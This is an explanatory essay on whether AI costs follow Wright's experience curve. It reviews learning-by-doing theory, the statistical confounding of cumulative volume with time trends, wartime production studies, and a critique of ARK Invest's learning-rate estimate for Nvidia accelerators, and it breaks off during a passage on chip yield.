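# Does AI get cheaper and better with experience, as manufactured goods do?

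## What the experience curve says and what it would mean for AI

An experience curve is the rule that the cost of making one more unit of a product falls by about the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. It is also called Wright's law, after Theodore P. Wright, an American aircraft engineer who published curves of this kind in 1936. Researchers have since fitted the rule to ships, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* puts the fall in the cost of solar panels at about 20% for every doubling of the number installed.

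AI has also become much cheaper and better within a few years, and the experience curve might describe this too. Whether it does matters for forecasts. If cost depends on how much an industry has produced, rather than only on how much time has passed, a slump in production slows improvement and a boom speeds it up.

### Wright's airplanes and the formula

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the hope of an airplane for every family apparently led him to plot cost against quantity. He put each airplane's sequence number on the horizontal axis and its cost, or one component such as labor, on the vertical. The curve fell and gradually flattened, and on logarithmic scales it became a straight line. The samples were small, fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than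 40 in another, but the pattern was regular enough to state exactly that the labor needed for the nth airframe was proportional to n to the power of −1/3. This relation became basic to the RAND Corporation's cost planning for the US Air Force, according to Ferguson (1969), in *Learning by Doing*.

A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

cost of a unit = a × (cumulative volume)^(−b)

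Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative volume is the number of units produced so far, and b is the learning exponent. Doubling the volume multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether from 10 to 20 units or from 10 million to 20 million. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.322 gives 2^(−0.322) = 0.8, a learning rate of 20%. Wright's exponent of 1/3 gives just under 21%. Older writers quote the share of the cost that remains after a doubling, so they call a 20% learning rate an "80% curve", and a higher number means slower learning.

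Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units, each unit now costs 100, and the learning rate is 20%. The unit cost will be 80 at 2,000 units, 64 at 4,000 and 51.2 at 8,000. But each doubling requires as many new units as the factory has already made. At a steady 1,000 units a year, the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. Cost therefore falls at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing, and when it does, it is hard to tell whether the fall comes from volume or from the passage of time.

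Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that Wright's claim concerned only one model of airplane in one plant, and that later readers have often taken the relationship as causal and based policy on it. The curve is now also applied to whole industries. In *Learning by doing*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) notes that the solar curve covers decades in which an expanding industry built one new factory after another, rather than a veteran workforce in an old factory. Because the same formula can describe such different kinds of improvement, it helps to distinguish the "experience curve", which is the pattern in the data, from "learning by doing", which is the claim that production caused the improvement.

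### Why producing might cut cost

Wright himself gave practical reasons for the fall in cost. Workers become more proficient, and fewer design changes interrupt them. The time spent setting up machines spreads over more units. Better tooling and standard procedures let less skilled people do the work.

If practice drives the improvement, work done by hand should show steeper curves than work paced by machines. Hirschmann (1964) reported this pattern in *Profit from the Learning Curve*. Where assembly made up three quarters of the direct labor and machine work one quarter, as in airframes, the learning rate was about 20%. With an even split it was about 15%, and with three quarters machine work about 10%. Even in oil refining, where there is very little direct labor, one unit took less time to process each 100,000 barrels as its total throughput grew, at a learning rate of about 10%. Hirschmann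 explained that operators learned how much safety margin the designers had built in, and engineers removed bottlenecks one by one. Gains from experience can therefore come from what an organization learns about its equipment, as well as from workers' manual skill.

The closest look at where such knowledge is held comes from a car factory. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant in the year after a major redesign. Average defects began at around 70 per car and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks, while the plant's equipment stayed essentially fixed. Then a second shift started, with new workers who had watched the line for a week. Their defect rate was below the first shift's almost at once, whereas they should have started near the beginning of the curve if the knowledge had belonged to the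 first shift's workers. Absences of experienced workers also made little difference. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's procedures and organization held most of the gains, and that production gave managers an opportunity to improve things but did not guarantee that they would. The knowledge was also partly specific to the product, as each new variant of the car arrived with many more defects and raised the defect rate of the variants already on the line.

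Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economic theory in 1962, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Growth models of the time assumed that technical progress came with the passage of time. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" (quoted in Geanakoplos, *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*) and objected that they give a government nothing to act on. He drew on the psychology of learning, which held that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from mere repetition. He therefore measured experience by cumulative gross investment, meaning all the capital equipment ever built, rather than by cumulative output. In his model, each new machine embodies what its makers had learned by the time they built it, so its efficiency depends on its serial number and does not improve afterwards. Groth (2015) notes in *Lecture notes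 in Economic Growth* that many later growth models dropped this last feature and let learning improve old and new equipment alike.

Taken strictly, Arrow's model implies that a plant that buys no new equipment cannot improve. The standard counterexample is the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. According to Ferguson, its output per worker rose by about 2% a year during fifteen years without new investment. That is real learning, but it is slow compared with the gains in industries that keep replacing their equipment. Learning that comes through new equipment, as in Arrow's model, may well account for more of a long industry-wide curve.

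### Improvement as a search

None of this explains why the curve is a power law rather than some other falling curve. One family of theories derives the shape from trial and error. John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) models a manufacturer who samples at random from a fixed stock of possible methods and keeps a new one only if it is cheaper. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues give a short version of the argument in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

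If a product has a single part, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then an attempt beats the current cost c with probability c. A successful attempt lands, on average, halfway between 0 and c, and so saves c/2. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2. At a cost of 0.5, half of attempts succeed on average, but at 0.1 only one in ten does, and each success saves less. As a rate of change, this is dc/dt = −c²/2, where t is the number of attempts, and its solution falls in proportion to 1/t. The exact average is 1/(1 + t), so the expected cost is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after ninety-nine. The result is a power law because each success halves the cost on average, while the chance of success falls in proportion to the cost. Here the exponent is 1, so cost halves with every doubling of attempts.

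Real products improve more slowly than that, and McNerney and colleagues trace the difference to the connections between parts. In their model a change to one part forces changes in others, so each attempt redraws the costs of a whole cluster of d parts, and the manufacturer accepts the result only if the cluster's total cost falls. Several draws now have to come out well together. Once costs have halved, an attempt on an isolated part succeeds half as often as before, but an attempt on a cluster of three succeeds only one eighth as often. The exponent becomes

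b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any single part (it equals 1 in the example above). With γd = 3 the exponent is 1/3 and the learning rate about 21%, which is Wright's figure for airframes. The total number of parts has no effect on the long-run rate; only their connections do. Where the connections are uneven, the part that is hardest to improve comes to dominate the cost, and progress arrives in occasional jumps separated by long flat stretches.

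In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the prediction on 27 technologies that had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They estimated connectedness by counting six words in patents, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear when one part of a design interferes with another. Technologies with fewer such words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. This supports the theory, but the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the word count is a rough measure. Basnet and Magee also cite an engineering reason to expect fast progress in computer chips. Chips handle information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. In machines that transmit a lot of power, the parts have to match and their side effects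 spread.

An important limit of the search theory for AI is that its horizontal axis counts attempts at improvement, not units produced. The theory yields an experience curve only if attempts rise roughly in step with production, and McNerney and colleagues list research spending, investment and even time as other possible proxies for attempts. A laboratory that never made anything for sale could produce the same curve. So a good fit to a power law is not by itself evidence that production caused the improvement.

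### Other reasons for cost to fall as volume rises

Economies of scale are the closest alternative to learning by doing as an explanation for falling costs. They depend on how much a plant produces per month or year, while learning depends on how much it has produced in total. The two effects can be similar in size. Hirschmann gives an engineers' rule of thumb that a processing plant with twice the capacity costs only about 1.6 times as much to build. Even without any learning, each doubling of plant size then cuts the construction cost per barrel of capacity by about 19%, which is very close to the classic learning rate.

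Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle shows how the effects of experience and scale mix. Mishina reports that direct labor fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. An experience curve fitted to the program gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But monthly deliveries also climbed from 5 airplanes to a peak of 362, so that rate includes any savings from larger scale. When Boeing cut B-17 output, labor rose to 21,357 hours per airframe in December 1944. A curve based on experience alone would not have predicted this increase, because cumulative output cannot fall.

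Input prices also change for reasons unrelated to learning. Cheaper metal or electricity lowers a product's cost even if its makers have learned nothing, and inflation can hide learning that did occur. In Hirschmann's figures for building refinery units, the learning rate was about 20% in constant dollars but only 6% without adjusting for inflation. Measuring labor hours, as Wright did, avoids this problem. Market prices are still affected by it, and they can also fall because competition has reduced the seller's profit.

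Improvement can also come from research that somebody pays for. In Arrow's model, new knowledge is a by-product of building equipment. Shell (1966), in *Toward A Theory of Inventive Activity and Capital Accumulation*, accepted that this happens but argued that a society can also speed up invention by devoting more resources to it directly. He built a model in which a share of output goes to that purpose. Robert Solow's *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’* combines the two processes. Continuous improvement lowers the labor per unit fairly smoothly as investment proceeds, while separate innovations arrive at random and cut it in jumps. If research is what drives improvement, a firm that raises output without funding any research should gain little.

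The last alternative explanation is a time trend, in which the technology improves at a steady yearly rate regardless of how much is produced. The improvement could come from general scientific advances or from discoveries in other industries. Under this explanation, a producer who shut down for five years would return to find the technology better.

### What counts as a unit in AI

A modern AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers from data, and a developer does it once for each model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and companies generally charge by the token. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a given result takes compared with an earlier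 date. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

Learning by doing in AI would mean that a developer's tenth training run gets more out of the same chips and data than its first did, because of what the staff learned from the previous nine. This is different from a model's improvement during training as it works through more data, which is a stage in making one product. Larger models trained on more data usually perform better still, but that is an effect of scale.

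An airplane is an obvious unit of production, but AI has no equally obvious one. The nearest is the chip, which factories make in large numbers and with defects they can count, although its design changes every few years. Tokens are also easy to count, but no worker gets practice by producing them. Any experience is gained by the engineers who run the service, and a token from a strong model is hardly the same good as one from a weak model. Large training runs are few and each differs from the last, so they are poorly suited to a curve based on repetition, though they fit Arrow's idea that people learn from new problems. An experiment on a training method comes closest to an attempt in Muth's sense, but experiments are paid research, so a curve drawn against them measures the returns to research rather than a by-product of production. User interactions provide experience through the product's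 use, which helps only if the developer can turn the resulting data into a better model.

The choice of unit changes the measured learning rate even when the costs are the same. Suppose the cost of an AI service halves in a year. If the chosen measure of volume doubled in that time, the learning rate is 50%. If a different measure grew eightfold, which is three doublings, the rate is about 21%. A learning rate for AI therefore means little without knowing what was counted. The cases cover chips, tokens, training runs, experiments and user interactions in turn. Software engineering then serves as a comparison, because people have been writing programs for decades and much of the work of building AI is programming.

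## Manufacturing: can experience be told apart from the passage of time?

The costs of many manufactured goods fit an experience curve well, but most of them fit a steady yearly decline almost equally well. Economists have worked out why the two explanations are hard to separate, and they have separated them in a few unusual cases, most notably American arms production in the Second World War.

### Why both rules fit

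The difficulty goes back to a piece of algebra that Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose that cumulative volume Z grows at a constant rate g and that cost c falls at a constant rate m. At time t,

Z = Z₀e^(gt) and c = c₀e^(−mt)

Solving the equation for volume gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting this in place of t in the equation for cost gives

c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is an experience curve with a learning exponent of b = m/g, although the derivation includes no assumption that volume affects cost. Any two quantities that change at constant percentage rates form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales.

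The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 12% a year over four decades, while cumulative production grew by about 32% a year, according to data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, and so does fitting the experience curve directly. That exponent corresponds to a learning rate of 23%, meaning that the price falls by 23% each time cumulative production doubles.

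The same data set gives an absurd result for milk. Milk improved by 2% a year, on a measure of performance rather than cost, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. The fitted exponent is 2.6, which means a learning rate of 83%. That is several times the rate for solar panels, but dairy farmers did not learn that much faster than solar panel makers. The rate is so high because cumulative production takes about a century to double at 0.7% a year, so fitting the curve attributes a century of agricultural progress to one doubling.

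### Forecasting the past

One way to compare the rules is to test how well each would have forecast past costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. For each past year, they fitted the rules only to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. They tested the experience curve, a time trend (which they call Moore's law), a rule that represents economies of scale by using annual instead of cumulative production, and combinations of these.

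The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but the time trend was close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The scale rule did worse over short periods, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that cumulative production contains some information that annual production lacks. They dropped a rule that combined volume with time because, although it fitted past data well, its forecasting errors were large and erratic. When two explanatory variables move almost together, a regression can fit the data about equally well with many different weights on them, so small random variations in the data determine the weights it produces.

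Nagy and colleagues explained the near tie with Sahal's algebra. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents closely matched the ratio m/g. Their database did not contain enough technologies with uneven production growth to tell the rules apart.

Even uneven production leaves cumulative production fairly smooth. Suppose that a factory's output has grown by 20% a year for a long time. Last year's output is then one sixth of everything it has ever made. If output now halves instead of growing, cumulative volume still rises by about 8%, compared with 20% in a normal year. A collapse in production becomes a mild slowdown in experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues derived a general formula for this. If the yearly growth of production has an average of g and a variance of s², the growth of cumulative production has a variance of about

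s² × tanh(g/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 when g is small. At 20% average growth, cumulative production keeps only about a tenth of the variance. Researchers who hope to see cost respond to changes in experience have very little change to work with.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues also fitted the curve in a different way. The usual method compares the level of cost with the level of cumulative volume, both as logarithms. But two series that each follow a steady trend will line up even if they have nothing to do with each other. They therefore compared yearly changes:

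change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative volume) + noise

The two methods also differ on what follows a shock, such as a shortage that raises the cost of a material. Under the usual method, the product's cost is assumed to return to its old trend line. In the version with changes, later progress starts from the new level. Their statistical checks generally favored this version. They also think it more plausible that additional experience brings additional progress than that a given total of experience determines a given cost. They concede that the method does not fully remove the risk of finding a false relationship, because cumulative volume grows at a similar rate each year.

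In hindcasts for 51 products, they fitted each rule to five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They supplied the experience curve with the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster could not have known. Even so, it did only slightly better than the time trend. Their formula for the expected squared error shows why:

σ² × [k + (k²/n) × F²/(P² + v)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, k is the number of years ahead and n is the number of yearly changes in the fit. P and F are the average growth rates of cumulative volume before and after the forecast date, and v is the variance of the earlier growth. If growth is perfectly steady and continues unchanged, v is zero and F equals P, so the last fraction is 1 and the formula is the same as for a time trend. The experience curve has an advantage only when past growth fluctuated, because the fluctuations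 make the slope easier to estimate.

The time trend also has a good forecasting record. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models it as a random walk with a steady drift. Across 53 technologies, a single formula described well how forecast errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues also cite work on technologies that improved substantially before they had been produced in large quantities.

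### How a time trend inflates the learning rate

Experience and outside progress may well operate together. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what an ordinary experience curve would then measure. Let b be the true learning exponent, and let h be the yearly fall in cost that has nothing to do with the product's own cumulative volume. When volume grows at rate g,

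yearly fall in cost = h + b × g

Someone who fits a curve to volume alone attributes the whole fall to volume, and so divides it by g:

fitted exponent = (h + bg)/g = b + h/g

The fitted exponent is therefore too high by h/g, the rate of outside progress divided by the growth rate of volume. For example, if the true exponent is 0.2, volume grows by 20% a year and outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year, then cost falls by 9% a year, of which experience contributes 4 points. The fitted exponent is 0.2 + 0.05/0.2 = 0.45, so a true learning rate of 13% appears as 27%.

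As long as volume keeps growing at 20%, this mistake doesn't affect forecasts, since 0.45 × 20% is also 9%. But if growth in cumulative volume slows to 5% a year, the true rate of cost decline falls to 6%, while the fitted curve predicts about 2%. If growth speeds up to 40%, the true decline is 13% and the prediction is 18%. The fitted curve overstates how much a change in volume growth affects costs. Nordhaus worried about energy models that choose between technologies partly by how much future cost each unit built today will save. With an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, such a model would understate the full cost of another unit by 39% to 51% if the progress came from something other than experience.

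Nordhaus's time effect, h, includes research, economies of scale, knowledge from other industries and fundamental inventions. The size of the bias depends on how h compares with g, the growth rate of volume, so rapid growth in volume does not prevent the bias if outside progress is rapid too.

Nordhaus tried the method on 34 American industries with data going back as far as 1947. With no time trend in the regression, only four had learning exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The median was 1.16 and the highest was above 10. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that the correlation between those with and without it was 0.009. These were mostly large, established industries with slow output growth, where h/g is likely to be greatest, so this was a harsh test. Even so, the results show that a fitted exponent can mean little if the regression leaves out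 the time trend.

### When price drives volume

Falling costs usually lead to lower prices, and lower prices lead to higher sales. In an experience curve, lower costs can therefore be the cause of higher volume rather than the result of it.

Nordhaus gives an example in which producers learn nothing from experience. Outside progress cuts a product's cost and price by 1% a year. Demand would have grown by 4% a year anyway, and each 1% fall in price adds another 1% to sales, so output grows by 5% a year. The fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13% even though the true rate is zero. If the true exponent is 0.25 instead, the fitted one is 0.4.

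Uneven growth alone does not solve this problem. If a lucky discovery makes a product cheaper one year, sales rise, and the lower cost can look like a result of the added experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that lasted for a while. Because buyers responded to price, the usual regressions still showed an effect of experience. A convincing test requires production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost.

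### Wartime production as an experiment

During the Second World War, cost had far less influence on production volume than it has in a normal market. American defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the state of the fighting determined what the armed forces ordered. The government began with twelve criteria for placing contracts, one of which was price. By March 1942 it had three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost still had some influence, since the military could favor the cheaper of two similar airplanes and efficient firms could hope for repeat orders.

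Production also became uneven. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month in September. By the following spring, output had dropped sharply, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. Across the wartime data, the correlations between time, monthly output and cumulative output ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, whereas they had all exceeded 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry.

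Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data. The first tracks monthly labor hours per unit in 152 series. Most are for aircraft, five are for ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives and are mainly for motor vehicles. The second gives the unit costs of 523 products, once early in the war and once late. They built it by matching a published record of monthly output with a formerly classified handbook of costs that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains monthly price indices for contracts of the War Department's branches.

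The researchers also had to estimate how much experience existed before the war, because the number of times experience doubled depends on the starting point. American factories had built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and about 300,000 during it. The researchers therefore assumed that each model had prior production equal to 20% of its wartime production. For the P-61 fighter, of which 680 were built, they assumed 136 earlier airplanes.

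Their main equation adds a time trend and a scale effect to the version with changes:

change in log cost = −h − b × (change in log cumulative volume) + s × (change in log monthly output) + noise

Here s measures the scale effect, and the constant h is the monthly fall in cost that happens whatever the level of production. When a plant builds little in a month, cumulative volume barely grows, so any fall in cost must come mostly from h. If cost falls faster in busy months, the extra fall gives an estimate of b. The researchers assumed the same h and b for every product within a data set, which let them pool thousands of observations.

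The scale effect turned out to be negligible. The other results were as follows, with experience and time in the equation.

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

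Taking the three together, the researchers conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise reports "roughly similar proportions". This is the best evidence that the experience curve is more than a coincidence between two trends, and it also shows how much the usual method overstates the effect of experience. When the researchers fitted the labor data in levels without a time trend, they got a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's, but their preferred method gave 14%. For unit costs and contract prices, adding the time trend cut the exponent by more than 40%.

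Some of the three results are more secure than others. The labor result held up under almost every check. In the contract prices, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the equation included a trend, and it disappeared when each branch had its own trend. Changing the assumptions about prewar experience often increased the share due to time, but only implausible assumptions pushed it above about 70%. The effect of experience on costs also varied widely between products.

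The trend in the labor data also shouldn't be read as the ordinary advance of technology, because at more than 20% a year it is far above any normal pace of economy-wide progress. Wartime plants were installing a lot of new machinery, and a machine that replaces workers reduces labor hours even if nobody learns anything. This also affects the estimate for experience, because machinery and cumulative output were growing together.

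### The Liberty ships

The wartime production of Liberty ships shows how large this problem can be. American shipyards built these standardized cargo vessels in great numbers, using steadily less labor per ship. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the improvement to learning by workers and organizations, and the ships became a standard example of learning by doing.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used the yards' records in the National Archives to obtain data that earlier studies had lacked on equipment investment and ship quality. The estimated learning rate was sensitive to the new investment data. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Thompson found that most of the gain in labor productivity came from additional equipment and that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning.

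Part of the gain in productivity also came at the expense of quality. In an earlier draft that examined Calship, one of the largest yards, Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. The fall in hours per ship therefore partly reflects a lower-quality product, not just more efficient production.

Military demand makes volume independent of price, but it does not correct for changes in equipment or quality. A shipyard that receives large orders will still buy cranes and do lower-quality work. A researcher has to measure equipment and quality directly, and for most products the necessary records do not exist.

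### Experience that fades

The usual curve also assumes that experience from the first unit ever made helps today's production as much as experience from the last one. Benkard tested this in *Learning and Forgetting* using the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labor hours for each.

The first 112 airplanes followed a typical experience curve, with a learning rate of 30%. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per airplane rose. Yearly production had swung between 4 and 42 airplanes as the airline business boomed and slumped, and no curve of hours against cumulative output could fit the whole history. Benkard tried adding a time trend, but the result implied that technology had been getting worse.

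Benkard then let experience decay. In this model, each month's stock of experience is a fraction δ of the previous month's stock, plus the airplanes built in that month:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

The best estimate of δ was about 0.96, so 61% of the experience at the start of a year was left at the end. Adding this one parameter reduced the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) from 12.9 to 2.9. Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978, and only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other. With both the loss of experience over time and the partial carryover between versions, the model reproduced the early fall in hours and the later rise. A strike in 1977, changes in the rate of production and changes in input prices explained the pattern less well.

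Benkard suggests that staff turnover explains much of the loss. Assembling an airliner depends heavily on skilled manual work, and a worker may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly before repeating it. The union contract increased turnover by letting senior employees move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One opening could lead to as many as ten job changes, each requiring retraining. On this account, Lockheed depended far more on individual workers than the car plant in Levitt and colleagues' study did.

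Forgetting changes what an experience curve predicts. If Lockheed had built airplanes at a constant rate with δ at 0.96, its stock of experience would have leveled off at 25 months' worth of output, and cost would have stopped falling. A high recent rate of production then matters more than a large historical total, which makes learning look much like economies of scale. Benkard notes that steady production can hide forgetting, because a 25% learning rate with some forgetting may fit the data as well as a 20% rate with none. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed for forgetting in the wartime data, the time trend's share of the improvement tended to increase slightly.

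### Four tests for a claim of learning by doing

The learning rate in an industry-wide experience curve can shrink sharply once the analysis accounts for time and for differences between products. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, gathered data on more than 4,400 rocket launches since 1960. The average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell by 21% for each doubling of the cumulative payload. Volume accounted for 79% of the variation in cost and a time trend for 74%, so the two fit the data about equally well. When Terzi and Nicoli counted volume separately for each family of rockets and removed effects common to all families in the same year, the learning rate fell to about 6%. Over the past three decades, a shift of payload toward cheaper rockets reduced the average cost more than improvement within each family did.

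The work on manufactured goods suggests four tests. Hardly any study passes all of them completely, and even the wartime study does not, so it would be unfair to demand that evidence about AI do so. When a study fails a test, its measured learning rate cannot be taken at face value, though the producers may still have learned from experience.

1. The unit stays the same. If quality falls, as it did with the Liberty ships, the curve exaggerates the improvement, and if quality rises, the curve understates it. When producers keep changing the design, the cost should refer to a fixed level of performance. Gains from switching to a new design should also be kept apart from gains in making an existing one.

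2. Volume is measured independently of cost. Suppose an analyst estimates volume by dividing a company's revenue by its price. Any error that makes the price too low then makes the volume too high, and the two will appear related even if they are not. Labor hours per airplane carry a milder form of this risk, because output is the divisor. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer checked for it by using earlier values of output and experience in place of the current ones, and their results did not change.

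3. Volume does not merely track time. Its growth has to speed up, slow down or stop, or else differ between producers at the same date, so that one can see whether cost responds. If growth has been steady throughout, the data reveal only the total, h + bg. Nobody can then calculate the learning rate without an estimate of h from somewhere else.

4. Rival causes are removed. They include larger plants, new equipment, cheaper inputs, progress in other industries and the effect of low prices on sales. An outside event that changes demand, such as a war, deals with the last of these, but the others have to be measured. Paid research is especially hard to exclude because firms tend to expand it along with production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could find no monthly research figures for individual products, so even their estimate of the effect of experience may include the results of research.

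## AI chips: the cost of computing power against the amount produced

Chips are the part of AI that factories mass-produce, so if AI follows an experience curve, the curve should be easiest to find in chips. Most AI systems run on accelerators, chips specialized for the multiplications that neural networks rely on. Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators and buys them from foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

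The investment firm ARK Invest (2022) fitted a curve to Nvidia's accelerators and reported a learning rate of 37.5%, well above the 20% or so found for airframes and solar panels. It equated this rate with costs falling 48% a year. It also forecast that computing power costing about $11,000 in 2014 would cost 5 cents in 2030.

### ARK's curve

ARK measured output in "relative compute units", or RCUs. Nvidia's K80 chip of 2014 counts as one RCU, and later chips score higher for faster circuits, better memory and quicker connections to other chips. ARK measured cost as the total cost of owning a chip for three years, including power and cooling. For the K80, this was $11,000, of which about $5,000 was the price of the chip and the rest was the cost of running it. Nvidia does not publish its prices, so ARK estimated them.

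| Chip | Year | RCUs | Total cost | Cost per RCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $11,408 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $15,840 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $18,408 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $23,544 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $34,452 | $59 |

The cost per RCU fell 193-fold in eight years, or 48% a year. Calculating the learning rate also requires an estimate of volume, which ARK pieced together from Nvidia's accounts, product documents and industry estimates. At a learning rate of 37.5%, which corresponds to a learning exponent of 0.68, a 193-fold fall in cost takes about 11.2 doublings, so the cumulative number of RCUs must have grown about 2,350-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. By Sahal's algebra, any steady 48% annual fall in cost combined with steady 2.6-fold annual growth in cumulative volume gives a learning rate of 37.5%, so the 48% and 37.5% figures describe the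 same trend and are not independent evidence for each other.

The trend also depends heavily on the last chip in the table. From the K80 to the A100, cost fell by 38% a year. It then fell tenfold in two years, because ARK rated one H100 as equal to 15 A100s. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI hardware, counts an H100 as only 3.2 A100s. At that ratio, the H100 would cost about $290 per RCU, and cost would have fallen by 37% a year over the eight years.

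Part of this disagreement concerns numerical precision. The H100 can calculate with 8-bit numbers where the A100 used 16-bit ones, which makes it faster but less exact. Researchers found that neural networks can train well with less exact numbers, so AI does benefit from the extra speed. But this gain came partly from research on training methods, and a factory could not have achieved it by making more K80s.

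### Counting the improvement as experience

A more basic problem with ARK's choice of unit is that a faster chip both lowers the cost per RCU and adds more RCUs to the cumulative total. The same improvement therefore moves the data along both axes.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 chips every year at the same price, and its research department doubles their speed each year. The cost of a unit of performance halves every year. Output measured in performance doubles every year, and after a few years cumulative output does too. The fitted learning rate is 50%, even if nobody has learned anything from making chips. If the company also doubled the number of chips it sold each year, its output of performance would quadruple yearly while cost still halved. The fitted learning rate would then drop to 29%, although the chips were improving just as fast.

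In general, if the price per chip is constant, performance per chip grows at a continuous rate a and the number of chips at a rate n, then

fitted exponent = a/(a + n)

Research alone produces a fairly good experience curve under this formula. The rising cost of each Nvidia chip complicates the calculation but does not remove this problem.

Counting chips instead of RCUs would avoid the double count. The 2,350-fold growth in RCUs combines growth in the number of chips with growth in their average performance. If the average chip in the 2022 total had been as powerful as an H100, average performance would have grown 587-fold and the number of chips only fourfold, or two doublings. The learning rate would then be roughly 93%.

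But the H100 had barely begun to ship. Epoch AI estimates that in 2022 Nvidia sold about 39,000 H100s and 730,000 A100s, including the A100's export version for China. If the average chip was as powerful as an A100, the number of chips grew about 62-fold, or six doublings, and the learning rate would be 59%. Under these two assumptions, improvement in the chips themselves accounts for about half to four fifths of the doublings that ARK treated as experience.

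A learning rate of 59% or 93% is not credible for a factory. As with the 83% for milk, the calculation attributes a long period of outside progress to a few doublings of volume. In ARK's figures, the number of transistors per chip rose only 5.6-fold between the K80 and the H100, while performance rose 587-fold. Much of the remaining gain came from new designs, such as tensor cores, circuits built specifically to multiply matrices, which Nvidia introduced in 2018. This design work is research, though selling more chips may help pay for it.

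### Learning inside the factory

Chip factories do learn from production, and the clearest measure of it is yield. A foundry etches many copies of a chip onto a silicon disc called a wafer, tests each copy and throws away the faulty ones. Yield is the share that works:

cost per working chip = cost of wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $1,000 at a yield of 10% and $111 at a yield of 90%. Engineers raise the yield by using information from each production run to adjust the manufacturing process. If the cost per chip fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, this ninefold fall would take about ten doublings. After that, perfect yield would save only another 10%, so this kind of learning runs out unless a new generation of chips restarts it.

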